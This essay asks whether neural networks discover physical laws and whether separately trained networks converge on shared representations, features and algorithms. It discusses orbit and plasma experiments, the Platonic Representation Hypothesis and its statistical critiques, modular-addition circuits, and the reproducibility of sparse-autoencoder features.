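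Lemos and colleagues accept that discovering a theory requires some assumptions, and theirs were strong. They even gave the network the logarithm of each distance, which turns every power law into a straight line and makes such laws easy to learn. But this helps an inverse cube as much as an inverse square, so the exponent had to come from the data. A constructivist can object that the data came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates positions from equations of motion fitted to observations. As with the forces between atoms, the network partly recovered what physicists had already put in. Still, the equations have to match the observations, and no choice of coordinates would make an inverse cube law fit them.

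### Two theories of a spring

Physicists can also write the same mechanics in more than one way. One way uses the Hamiltonian, which in simple cases is kinetic energy plus potential energy. Another uses the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a weight on a spring with position $x$ and velocity $y$, in suitable units,

$$H = \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac12 x^2, \qquad L = \tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac12 x^2.$$

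In the Hamiltonian version, the acceleration is minus the rate at which $H$ changes with $x$, while in the Lagrangian version it is the rate at which $L$ changes with $x$. Both give $-x$, so watching the spring for longer will never favour one theory over the other.

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either theory. It learned a function like $H$ or $L$ for each physical system, and a single rule, shared by all the systems, for turning these functions into accelerations. The rule was a weighted sum of 172 possible terms. The researchers trained many copies that differed only in their random starting values, and treated each as a separate scientist.

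When trained only on a spring and a pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the copies learned something close to a Hamiltonian. As the researchers added gravity and more complicated systems, the copies shifted towards the Lagrangian and relied on fewer terms. Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists agree, with some caveats.

The finding has two important caveats. The networks received positions and velocities, but the Hamiltonian needs momentum, which is not proportional to velocity in some of the harder systems. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates prevented the Hamiltonian from working there, which makes the shift less surprising. The researchers' choice of coordinates therefore decided which theory won. The agreement between copies is also partly agreement about predictions. For the simpler systems, the quantity that the researchers compared across copies was mainly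 the true acceleration, which any accurate network has to compute.

Platonists can accept both theories, since they describe the same motions and physicists know how to translate between them. But this experiment gives little support to platonists who expect learners to converge on one way of writing the law.

### Who found the law?

On a platonist reading, the law was in the data all along and the right bias exposed it. Liu and colleagues limited the network's memory to two positions, but they didn't give it the rule for how gravity weakens with distance. If they had simulated a universe with an inverse cube law, the network would have learned a different force under the same restriction. Their knowledge of physics therefore explains why they chose the restriction, but not why it worked.

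A constructivist will ask why Liu and colleagues stopped at two positions. They chose that number because they knew Newton's law needs no more. They looked for the force because they knew it mattered, and they acknowledge that linear probing requires knowing what to look for. Researchers who believed only that orbits are ellipses could have stopped at a hundred positions, where the network predicted better, and announced that it had found the true theory.

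Scientists would have a reason to prefer Newton's force law even if they did not already know it was correct. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, observe that machine learning usually judges a model by its predictions for data held back from training. Scientists also want a theory to explain several kinds of data and to connect with other well-confirmed principles. Unlike an ellipse fitted to the orbit of Mars, Newton's law does this, since it covers tides and falling stones as well as planets. Hogg and Villar are not naive realists about such theories, however, and point out that general relativity replaced Newtonian gravity while the data remained.

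The orbit experiments support the conditional form of platonism, that a learner with a suitable bias can find real structure. They give much less support to the claim that learners will find structure nobody has found before, because researchers who know the answer can keep adjusting the bias until the learner finds it. To test that claim, researchers would have to fix the bias in advance, obtain a law they did not know, and confirm it with later observations. They would also have to report the biases that failed, since someone who tries enough of them will eventually get an interesting formula by luck.

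In 2024 Hogg and Villar wrote that the hope of finding new theories in this way had not yet led to any important discoveries. Fu and colleagues took a small step towards the test by including two invented systems that appear in no textbook, but they had written the equations themselves.

A study of dusty plasma, an ionised gas with charged grains of dust floating in it, comes closer. In 2025 the physicists Wentao Yu, Justin Burton and colleagues trained a network on the grains' movements in a laboratory. They built in some symmetries but did not require the forces between two grains to be equal and opposite, and they found that the forces were not. The surrounding gas takes up the difference. They also found that how the force fades with distance depends on the grains' size, contrary to a common assumption. They checked their model by estimating the grains' masses in two independent ways.

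The designers had not put this in, so the constructivist's complaint about the orbit experiments is weaker here. The result still only corrects a familiar kind of force law, within a framework that physicists supplied. It also shows how much depends on choosing the right bias. The assumption of equal and opposite forces, which helped Lemos and colleagues find gravity, would have been a mistake in the plasma.

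### Checking only the surprises

Later confirmation is useful only if scientists check expected results as well as unexpected ones. Hogg and Villar warn that machine learning can make this harder. Cosmologists, for example, compare their observations with simulations of the universe, but running enough simulations can take more computing power than they have. They therefore train an emulator, a network that imitates the simulation with a fraction of the computation.

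Suppose one experiment that relies on an emulator gives the expected result and another gives a startling one about the mass of the neutrino. The emulator might be slightly wrong in either case, but repeating an analysis with full simulations takes so much computing that scientists will probably do it only for the startling result. If emulator errors lead ten research groups to a surprising result and ten to the expected one, scientists following this policy will correct the first ten errors and leave the other ten in the literature, making the accepted view look better supported than it is.

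Hogg and Villar see no simple fix. Scientists could repeat every analysis with full simulations, but that would make the emulator unnecessary. Tests on held-out cases help, but they cannot cover every starting condition. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues passed such tests almost perfectly, even though its answers about force implied nonsense. A constructivist can fairly say that scientists' expectations here help to shape the patterns they report. A platonist can reply that the ten remaining errors are errors because full simulations, or better observations, would show them to be wrong.

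The same asymmetry affects the search for laws inside networks. When a network failed to encode gravity, researchers had good reason to look for a fault in its design, and they found several. They have much less reason to look for faults in a network that encodes Newton's force.

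## Whether separately trained networks represent things alike

In the orbit experiments, two networks could both predict a planet's path while one encoded the ellipse and the other the force. Huh and colleagues expect such differences to shrink as networks become more capable. Several research groups have tested this prediction on networks trained on images, text and video.

Representational alignment is the degree to which two networks treat the same inputs as similar and dissimilar. To measure it, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each one arranges them. They cannot compare the networks' vectors number by number, because one network may encode a photograph as 768 numbers and another as 1,024. Even if the lengths match, one network's vectors may be a rotated version of the other's.

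### Neighbours and tables of similarities

The mutual nearest-neighbour score considers only which inputs are close together. For each input $i$, one finds its $k$ closest neighbours in network A, $N_A(i)$, and in network B, $N_B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If the lists have ten entries each and share three on average, the score is 0.3. The distances to the neighbours do not affect the score.

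Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs, including distant ones. One subtracts each network's average vector from all its vectors and then makes a table of the dot products between them. Call the two tables $K$ and $L$. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This works much like a correlation between the tables. It equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

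The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two networks each encode six photographs as a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Van | Lorry | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ is a perfect 1. But network A puts the vehicles between the animals and the trees, while network B puts the trees in the middle, so the CKA is only 0.25.

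### Photographs and captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks that differed in design, training method and training images. They tested each network on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the network reached 80 per cent of the best performance on it. Then they gave all the networks the same 1,000 photographs of places and calculated the neighbour score with $k=10$. Networks that solved more tasks were more alike than those that solved fewer. But 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design, each trained on a different collection of real or artificial images. These were probably mostly weaker networks, so differences in their training images could explain some of the result.

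Huh and colleagues' best-known experiment compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more image-caption pairs the two lists had in common. Language models that matched one of the vision networks more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

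The vision network CLIP scored highest, but it was trained with captions, so its agreement with language models is less surprising. Further training on image classification lowered its scores.

The top score of about 0.16 in the main comparison amounts to only 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give much less. Each image has 1,023 possible neighbours, so if the lists were unrelated, each entry in one would have a probability of 10/1,023 of appearing in the other. The expected score is therefore

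$$\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{10}{1023}\approx 0.01.$$

Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

The score also depended on how they read the networks. They represented each caption by averaging the vectors for all its words and word fragments, because the vector for the last one alone gave no strong sign of agreement. They also compared many pairs of layers and reported the best match, so the score expected by chance is slightly higher than 0.01.

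### Chance similarity in large networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this search for the best layers, together with the size of the networks, can make the networks appear to converge when they do not.

The first distortion comes from width, the number of entries in a layer's vectors. Suppose two networks assign $d$ random numbers to each of $n$ photographs, so that they have nothing in common. With many numbers per photograph, different photographs have vectors at nearly right angles to one another. Both tables of dot products then have large values where a photograph meets itself and small values everywhere else. The tables look alike, but only because each photograph resembles itself. For random numbers of this kind, CKA comes out at about

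$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 photographs, two networks that produced independent random numbers would score about 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real networks don't produce independent random numbers, so width usually inflates their scores less, but the inflation still grows with width if the number of photographs stays the same. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width.

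The second distortion comes from depth, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare and so more chances at a high score. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while networks with 25 and 40 layers have 1,000. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

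Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a shuffling test. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, so that a picture of a church might get the caption for a frog, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After several hundred shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

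where $s$ is the original score. Suppose a small pair of networks has a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.15, while a large pair has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52. The original score doubles with size, but the corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.17.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the images and models from the original experiment. The table gives the correlation between each measure of similarity and the language model's capability:

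| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA adjusted to average zero by chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures are global, meaning they use distances or similarities across the whole set. On these measures, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance would predict, but much or all of the increase in similarity with capability disappeared. The neighbour scores still showed that increase.

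Searching over layers for the best match also doesn't explain the neighbour score of 0.16. If the 1,024 items were independent, chance scores for one pair of layers would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the best of 1,000 pairs would typically score only about 0.013.

Two networks can agree on which items are near each other without agreeing on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues tested for agreement on distance with a version of CKA that responds to exact distances between very close items. After correction, the score was close to zero, and for most pairs of networks they could not distinguish it from chance. The test could reveal little, however, because at such a narrow setting nearly every photograph counts as similar only to itself. With a somewhat wider setting, they did find agreement.

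They conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*, and say it "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis. Sharing neighbourhoods is a weaker condition than sharing a complete layout, because networks can have the same neighbourhoods but different layouts, as the six photographs show.

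Huh and colleagues had seen signs of this themselves. They tried CKA first and found only a weak trend, which became clearer as they considered fewer neighbours. They chose the neighbour score partly for the sensible reason that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But their idealised proof about cameras and microphones implied agreement on all similarities, including those between unrelated things.

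### Local neighbourhoods or links without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The results therefore cannot show whether networks fail to agree on the global arrangement or on the distances.

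To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree of 1,024 items has 1,023 links. For each pair of networks, they calculated the share of links that the two trees have in common and corrected it with the shuffling test. The overlap was greater than chance in all 204 pairs and generally grew with the networks' size. They conclude that global structure also converges when distances are ignored.

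They then brought distances back in gradually. If both networks link two items, the link counts for

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two networks after adjusting for overall scale. Here $\tau$ sets how strict the comparison is. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 when $\tau=1$, 0.39 when $\tau=0.1$, and almost nothing when $\tau=0.01$. The averages fell as follows, as a percentage of the score that ignores distances:

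| $\tau$ | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

A stricter test can only lower the score, so some fall was inevitable. More importantly, the score's growth with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text.

These figures suggest that distances differ only moderately between networks. When $\tau=1$, each shared link's weight is its shorter length divided by its longer one, so the two lengths are typically within roughly 15 per cent of each other. But this closeness is not very impressive, because distances between vectors with hundreds of entries tend to be similar anyway.

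### Does the tree measure anything new?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the tree is less global than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. In the example with six photographs, both spanning trees link the dog to the wolf, the van to the lorry and the oak to the elm. Their other two links differ because network A joins the animals to the vehicles, while network B joins the animals to the oak and elm. The spanning trees therefore share three of their five links even though the networks disagree about the overall layout.

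In real vision and language networks, Shi and colleagues found that nearest neighbours accounted for about 88 per cent of the shared links. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict, but did not clearly increase with size. An earlier paper by You and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.968 between the tree overlap and the neighbour score, and took it to mean that local and global agreement grow together. That correlation is unsurprising if the two measures mostly count the same links.

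Shi and colleagues also question the evidence that global agreement does not grow. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions a layer's vectors effectively spread over. With 1,024 photographs, the chance level is about 0.10 if both layers spread over 100 directions and 0.34 if both spread over 350. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10, and another has a CKA of 0.35 with a chance level of 0.34. The best score is 0.40, from the first pair, but the best score after shuffling is about 0.34, from the second. Correcting 0.40 for a chance level of 0.34 gives only 0.09, whereas using the first pair's own chance level would give 0.33.

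Something like this may have happened with the LLaMA language models, where the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Gröger and colleagues' explanation may not cover every global measure. By their analysis, the adjusted version of CKA has an average chance level of zero for every pair of layers, so the correction should change it very little. Yet they found that with the correction, its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

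### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Training methods can produce this pattern without giving networks different information. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which two networks learn from the same source but with different objectives. If the first network assigns two items a squared distance $D$, the second approaches

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is a setting of the training. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.1 and 1 become 0.19 and 1.26. The larger is ten times the smaller in the first network but less than seven times in the second. The order stays the same, so the networks agree perfectly on neighbours, while their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

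Even two runs of the same program can produce networks with different internal vectors. Shi and colleagues studied a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it through a final linear step. The network can stretch its internal vectors in one direction without changing its outputs, as long as the final step shrinks them back. Without further constraints, the random starting values determine how much stretching remains after training. More data does not remove it, but a common penalty on large weights does.

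A platonist can use these results to argue that distances are partly a matter of convention, like the choice between miles and kilometres, though here the conversion need not be a constant factor. But the proofs cover only simplified models, and several of their predictions failed in experiments on trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions. The proofs show how distances could differ between networks that have learned the same things, but not that this explains the differences found in large vision and language models.

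### A million captioned images

The original experiment used only 1,024 images. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues repeated it with far more. According to Shi and colleagues, the neighbour score collapses on the larger sets if one still compares ten neighbours, but not if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of images. For a million images, that would mean comparing about 10,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share only coarse structure.

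Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the collapse occurs because the test gets harder as images are added. Among 1,024 images, the ten closest to a photograph of a sheepdog might include several other dogs and a few sheep. Among a million, all ten might be sheepdogs in nearly the same pose, and a caption that says only "a sheepdog in a field" cannot distinguish them from other sheepdogs. In their own tests, the score stayed nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images.

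This reply explains the collapse but does not remove the limit that the collapse reveals. The original experiment counted the closest 1 per cent of the images as neighbours. That is local compared with the whole set, but networks could still disagree considerably about which images are most alike.

All these comparisons also rely heavily on language models from 2022 and 2023. The hypothesis is about what happens as models become more capable, so repeating the comparisons with today's much stronger models would test it better.

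### Networks that predict what happens next

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested world models, networks that predict the next state of an environment from recent states and a chosen action, such as pushing a block to the left. They expected that learning to predict the same environment would make different world models more alike.

Each of their models combined a fixed, ready-made vision network with a predictor that they trained. The predictors shared a transformer design, but the vision networks differed. Some had learned to match pictures with text, some to fill in missing parts of pictures, and one was ResNet, a convolutional network. The researchers trained a predictor for each vision network in five simulated environments, including a maze and tasks with a rope and granular material. They compared the predictors' neighbourhoods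 with those of a reference model that had planned well across the tasks.

Models with transformer-based vision networks generally became more like the reference during training, but the model with ResNet did not. The similarity usually dropped when the pictures first passed through a predictor and then often rose again with further training, so it was not simply left over from the vision networks.

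The exception, the ResNet model, is hard to interpret. It was the worst planner in four of the five environments, so its representations may differ from the reference's because it is weak. In the maze, however, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for three models built on larger versions of the reference's vision network. Those three had neighbourhoods much closer to the reference's, so similar success did not require similar neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that success and neighbourhood similarity seem partly independent.

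Model stitching joins part of one network to part of another through a small trained adapter. If the combination still works, the second network can use what the first has encoded. Several pairs of good models still planned well after stitching. This is a more practical test than counting neighbours, though the adapter can itself compensate for some differences between the networks. Because all the predictors had the same design, their success is only weak evidence about networks that differ throughout.

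### What 1.6 neighbours out of ten could mean

A score of 0.16 need not involve detailed agreement. Suppose the 1,024 images fall into 16 topics of 64 images each, such as birds, churches and ships. Suppose also that a vision network and a language model both recognise the topics but arrange the images within each topic at random. Every image has 63 others in its topic, and each network picks ten of them as neighbours. The expected score is

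$$\frac{10}{63}\approx 0.16.$$

With a million images in the same 16 topics, the score for ten neighbours would fall to 0.00016, while the score for 10,000 neighbours would still be 0.16. Koepke and colleagues found this pattern. If both networks improved and recognised 32 topics of 32 images each, the original score would rise to 0.32, so scores could be growing with capability because better networks sort images more finely into shared kinds.

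Real networks do not arrange images at random within topics, and the same average could come from close agreement on some images and none on others. Still, the calculation shows that the score by itself does not support the claim that networks are approaching one complete table of similarities. It does support the weaker claim that networks trained on images and on text sort things into broadly the same kinds, and that better networks do so more. A platonist should welcome this, since the language models were given no pictures to sort.

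Captions leave out most of what an image shows, so the low score also doesn't establish that the networks represent the world in fundamentally different ways. Two vision networks given the same photographs receive the same information. If highly capable ones consistently represented different photographs as neighbours, that would be much stronger evidence against convergence.

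## Whether the agreement reaches features and algorithms

Two networks can arrange their inputs identically and still use different features. Suppose one network encodes each disc by its size and brightness, $(s, b)$, and another by the rotated mixtures $(u, v)$ from the earlier example. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the neighbour score and CKA are both 1. But size is a single entry in the first network's vector and a combination of both entries in the second's. Networks can also reach the same output by different procedures, just as one person may work out 12 × 15 by long multiplication and another by adding up fifteen twelves. Both get 180, so the answer doesn't show which method either person used.

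### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, a claim they called universality. They defined a feature as a meaningful direction in a layer's vector space. This direction often corresponds to a single neuron, which supplies one entry of the vector. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features".

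Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at one orientation, while its neighbours cover the other orientations. They tested these neurons in InceptionV1, a vision network, using artificial curves and rotated photographs. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They found curve detectors in four network designs, all of which also contained high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background.

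Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" because it covered only a couple of simple features. They also warned that two neurons can respond to nearly the same photographs for different reasons. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies.

Researchers may also notice mainly the features they recognise. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and few people would think to look for it in another network. If only the recognisable tenth of each network's neurons matched those in other networks, a survey of recognisable neurons would still show perfect agreement. The high-low frequency detectors partly answer this worry, because Olah and colleagues had not expected them. But almost any program that analyses small patches of photographs has a use for edges and curves, so finding them in many networks is weak evidence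 that networks also share a feature for dogs.

### Adding on a clock face

Simple arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can work out the whole procedure. On a twelve-hour clock, nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, which is an example of modular addition. Rotation gives the same answer. At 30 degrees per hour, 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

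A network can store each number as a point on a circle, $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$, and add two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 5 and 9 this gives $(-0.87)(0) - (0.5)(-1) = 0.5$, the cosine of 60 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer had learned to add this way.

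*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that procedure the Clock and described another, the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 5 and 9 lies halfway from the centre towards 7. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim at 1, and that of 12 and 2 is in the same direction, a little inside the rim. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions closest to each line are slices of the disc. This takes averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication. Transformers can multiply using attention, the mechanism that controls how much information passes between positions in the input.

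The Pizza has trouble adding opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7 but a different sum. Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 hours, which has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones are still difficult. The network compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

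To tell the procedures apart, they compared the scores a network gives to each possible answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$. With $w$ as the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the procedures predict

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. In a transformer with attention fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

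They then varied the strength of the attention. Networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. All these networks had the same task and answered every test sum correctly, so on this account their design determined which procedure they learned.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle itself as a robust finding across studies of modular addition. In Zhong and colleagues' study, however, only 34 per cent of successful one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for circles, and at most 12 per cent of deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

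### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. For example, the sum of 5 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so on a twelve-hour clock the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

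The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split like this. McCracken and colleagues think networks do something similar but approximate, with each circle favouring a group of answers that are close together in its own ordering. In their simplified model, the score for a candidate $k$ is

$$h(k) = \sum_{f} \cos\frac{2\pi f(k-a-b)}{59},$$

where each $f$ is the number of steps between consecutive numbers on one circle. Three circles in a network that Zhong and colleagues examined had steps of 17, 3 and 44. The right answer scores 1 on each, or 3 in total. An answer that is too high by one scores 0.95 on the circle with steps of 3, which is nearly as good, but −0.24 and −0.03 on the others. Its total is only 0.69.

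This algorithm is looser than the one McCracken and colleagues set out to find. They expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the clock could be split. With 66 hours, networks were more likely to learn circles that split it exactly, but they often learned only one such circle alongside others that did not. The researchers then widened their definition to cover both. A constructivist could complain that they stretched the description until every network fitted, but the wider version still makes a prediction that could have failed: the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. Most of their networks behaved this way. The exception was one-layer networks without learned encodings of the numbers, which used every possible circle. The researchers do not know why.

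Part of the dispute is about facts rather than what to call the algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the layer just after the attention in one of the original Clock networks. If the network had already added the angles, each circle's results there should have formed a circle. They formed a filled disc instead, as in a Pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, the researchers concluded that the two designs learn nearly the same thing and that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. The two critical papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent checks on each other.

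A design that keeps the two numbers side by side, without adding their encodings, learned a different shape, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as agreement, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc. How far the networks agree therefore depends on how one describes them:

| Description | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | Complete |
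| Abstract algorithm | Complete, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape in the first layer | A disc in three designs, a doughnut in one |
| Ordering of numbers on each circle | Varies between networks |

The right level of description depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know its particular circles, but these are irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether networks tend to rediscover the same mathematics. This supports the moderate constructivist claim that aims select a pattern. It doesn't make the verdict arbitrary, since at each level the networks either match or do not. But agreement becomes less impressive as the description becomes more general, because fewer possible networks would violate it. Even so, the abstract algorithm excludes a network that had memorised a table of all 3,481 sums, though that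 network would give the same answers.

### Lists of features

Nobody has a formula for what a language model should do, so researchers often start by trying to list its features. Single neurons make a poor list, since so many respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an additional network that rewrites each of the model's vectors $\mathbf h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

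$$\mathbf h \approx \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf e_i, \qquad \text{with nearly every } z_i = 0.$$

Each direction $\mathbf e_i$ is a candidate feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly it is present. A typical dictionary might have 16,384 directions and use 64 of them for each vector. Training adjusts the dictionary until these short sums reproduce the model's vectors well. Many researchers hoped the result would be the list of features the model really uses.

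Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired features between runs and counted a pair as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that rebuild the vector had a cosine of at least 0.7, meaning they were within about 45 degrees of each other. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, they shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

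The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some made good sense. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in another run responded to letters inside longer words.

Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. An older type of SAE was more consistent than the newer type they mainly used. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

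Both SAEs described the same network, so their disagreement comes from the SAEs and does not show that different networks have different features. It does limit what SAEs can establish. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if separate runs disagree badly, they cannot all be recovering the true features well.

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not basic units either. They trained one SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary, and it broke many of them into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features also change with the size of the dictionary, since a larger dictionary may replace a general feature with several specific ones. How finely the features divide things therefore depends on the size the researcher chooses, whereas a platonist looking for atoms of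 meaning would want the division to stop at some point.

### Different axes in the same space

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model and dictionary were smaller and the test left out the detecting direction, so it doesn't show that SAEs have improved.

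Gerasimov and colleagues removed features and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next word. Removing stable features, the ones that kept reappearing, hurt its predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. The unstable features more often responded to details of spelling and punctuation, and the stable ones to phrases and broader meanings.

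Even the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of the model's vector space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Suppose one SAE uses three perpendicular directions and another uses the direction midway between them. Its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, below the threshold of 0.7, so it would count as missing from the first SAE, even though a combination of the three directions reproduces it exactly. Here the platonist and the constructivist each have a point, because the model determines the region, while the random start affects which directions the SAE uses within it.

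Better methods can reduce the disagreement. A standard SAE estimates the strengths $z_i$ in one step. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces this step with a separate search for each vector's best short sum, and reports substantially more consistent dictionaries in vision and language models. The problem persists for standard SAEs. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies them to networks that solve physics equations, matched features from different runs had an average cosine of only about 0.35.

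More consistency across runs would make SAEs more useful, but it would not prove that their features are real, since the runs might agree only because they share a bias. A sensible description of a feature would not prove this either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues showing that SAEs produced plausible-looking features even from transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Removing a feature and observing how the model's behavior changes provides better evidence. By that test, the stable features of GPT-2 look more like parts of the model than the unstable ones do.

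### Same picture, different interiors

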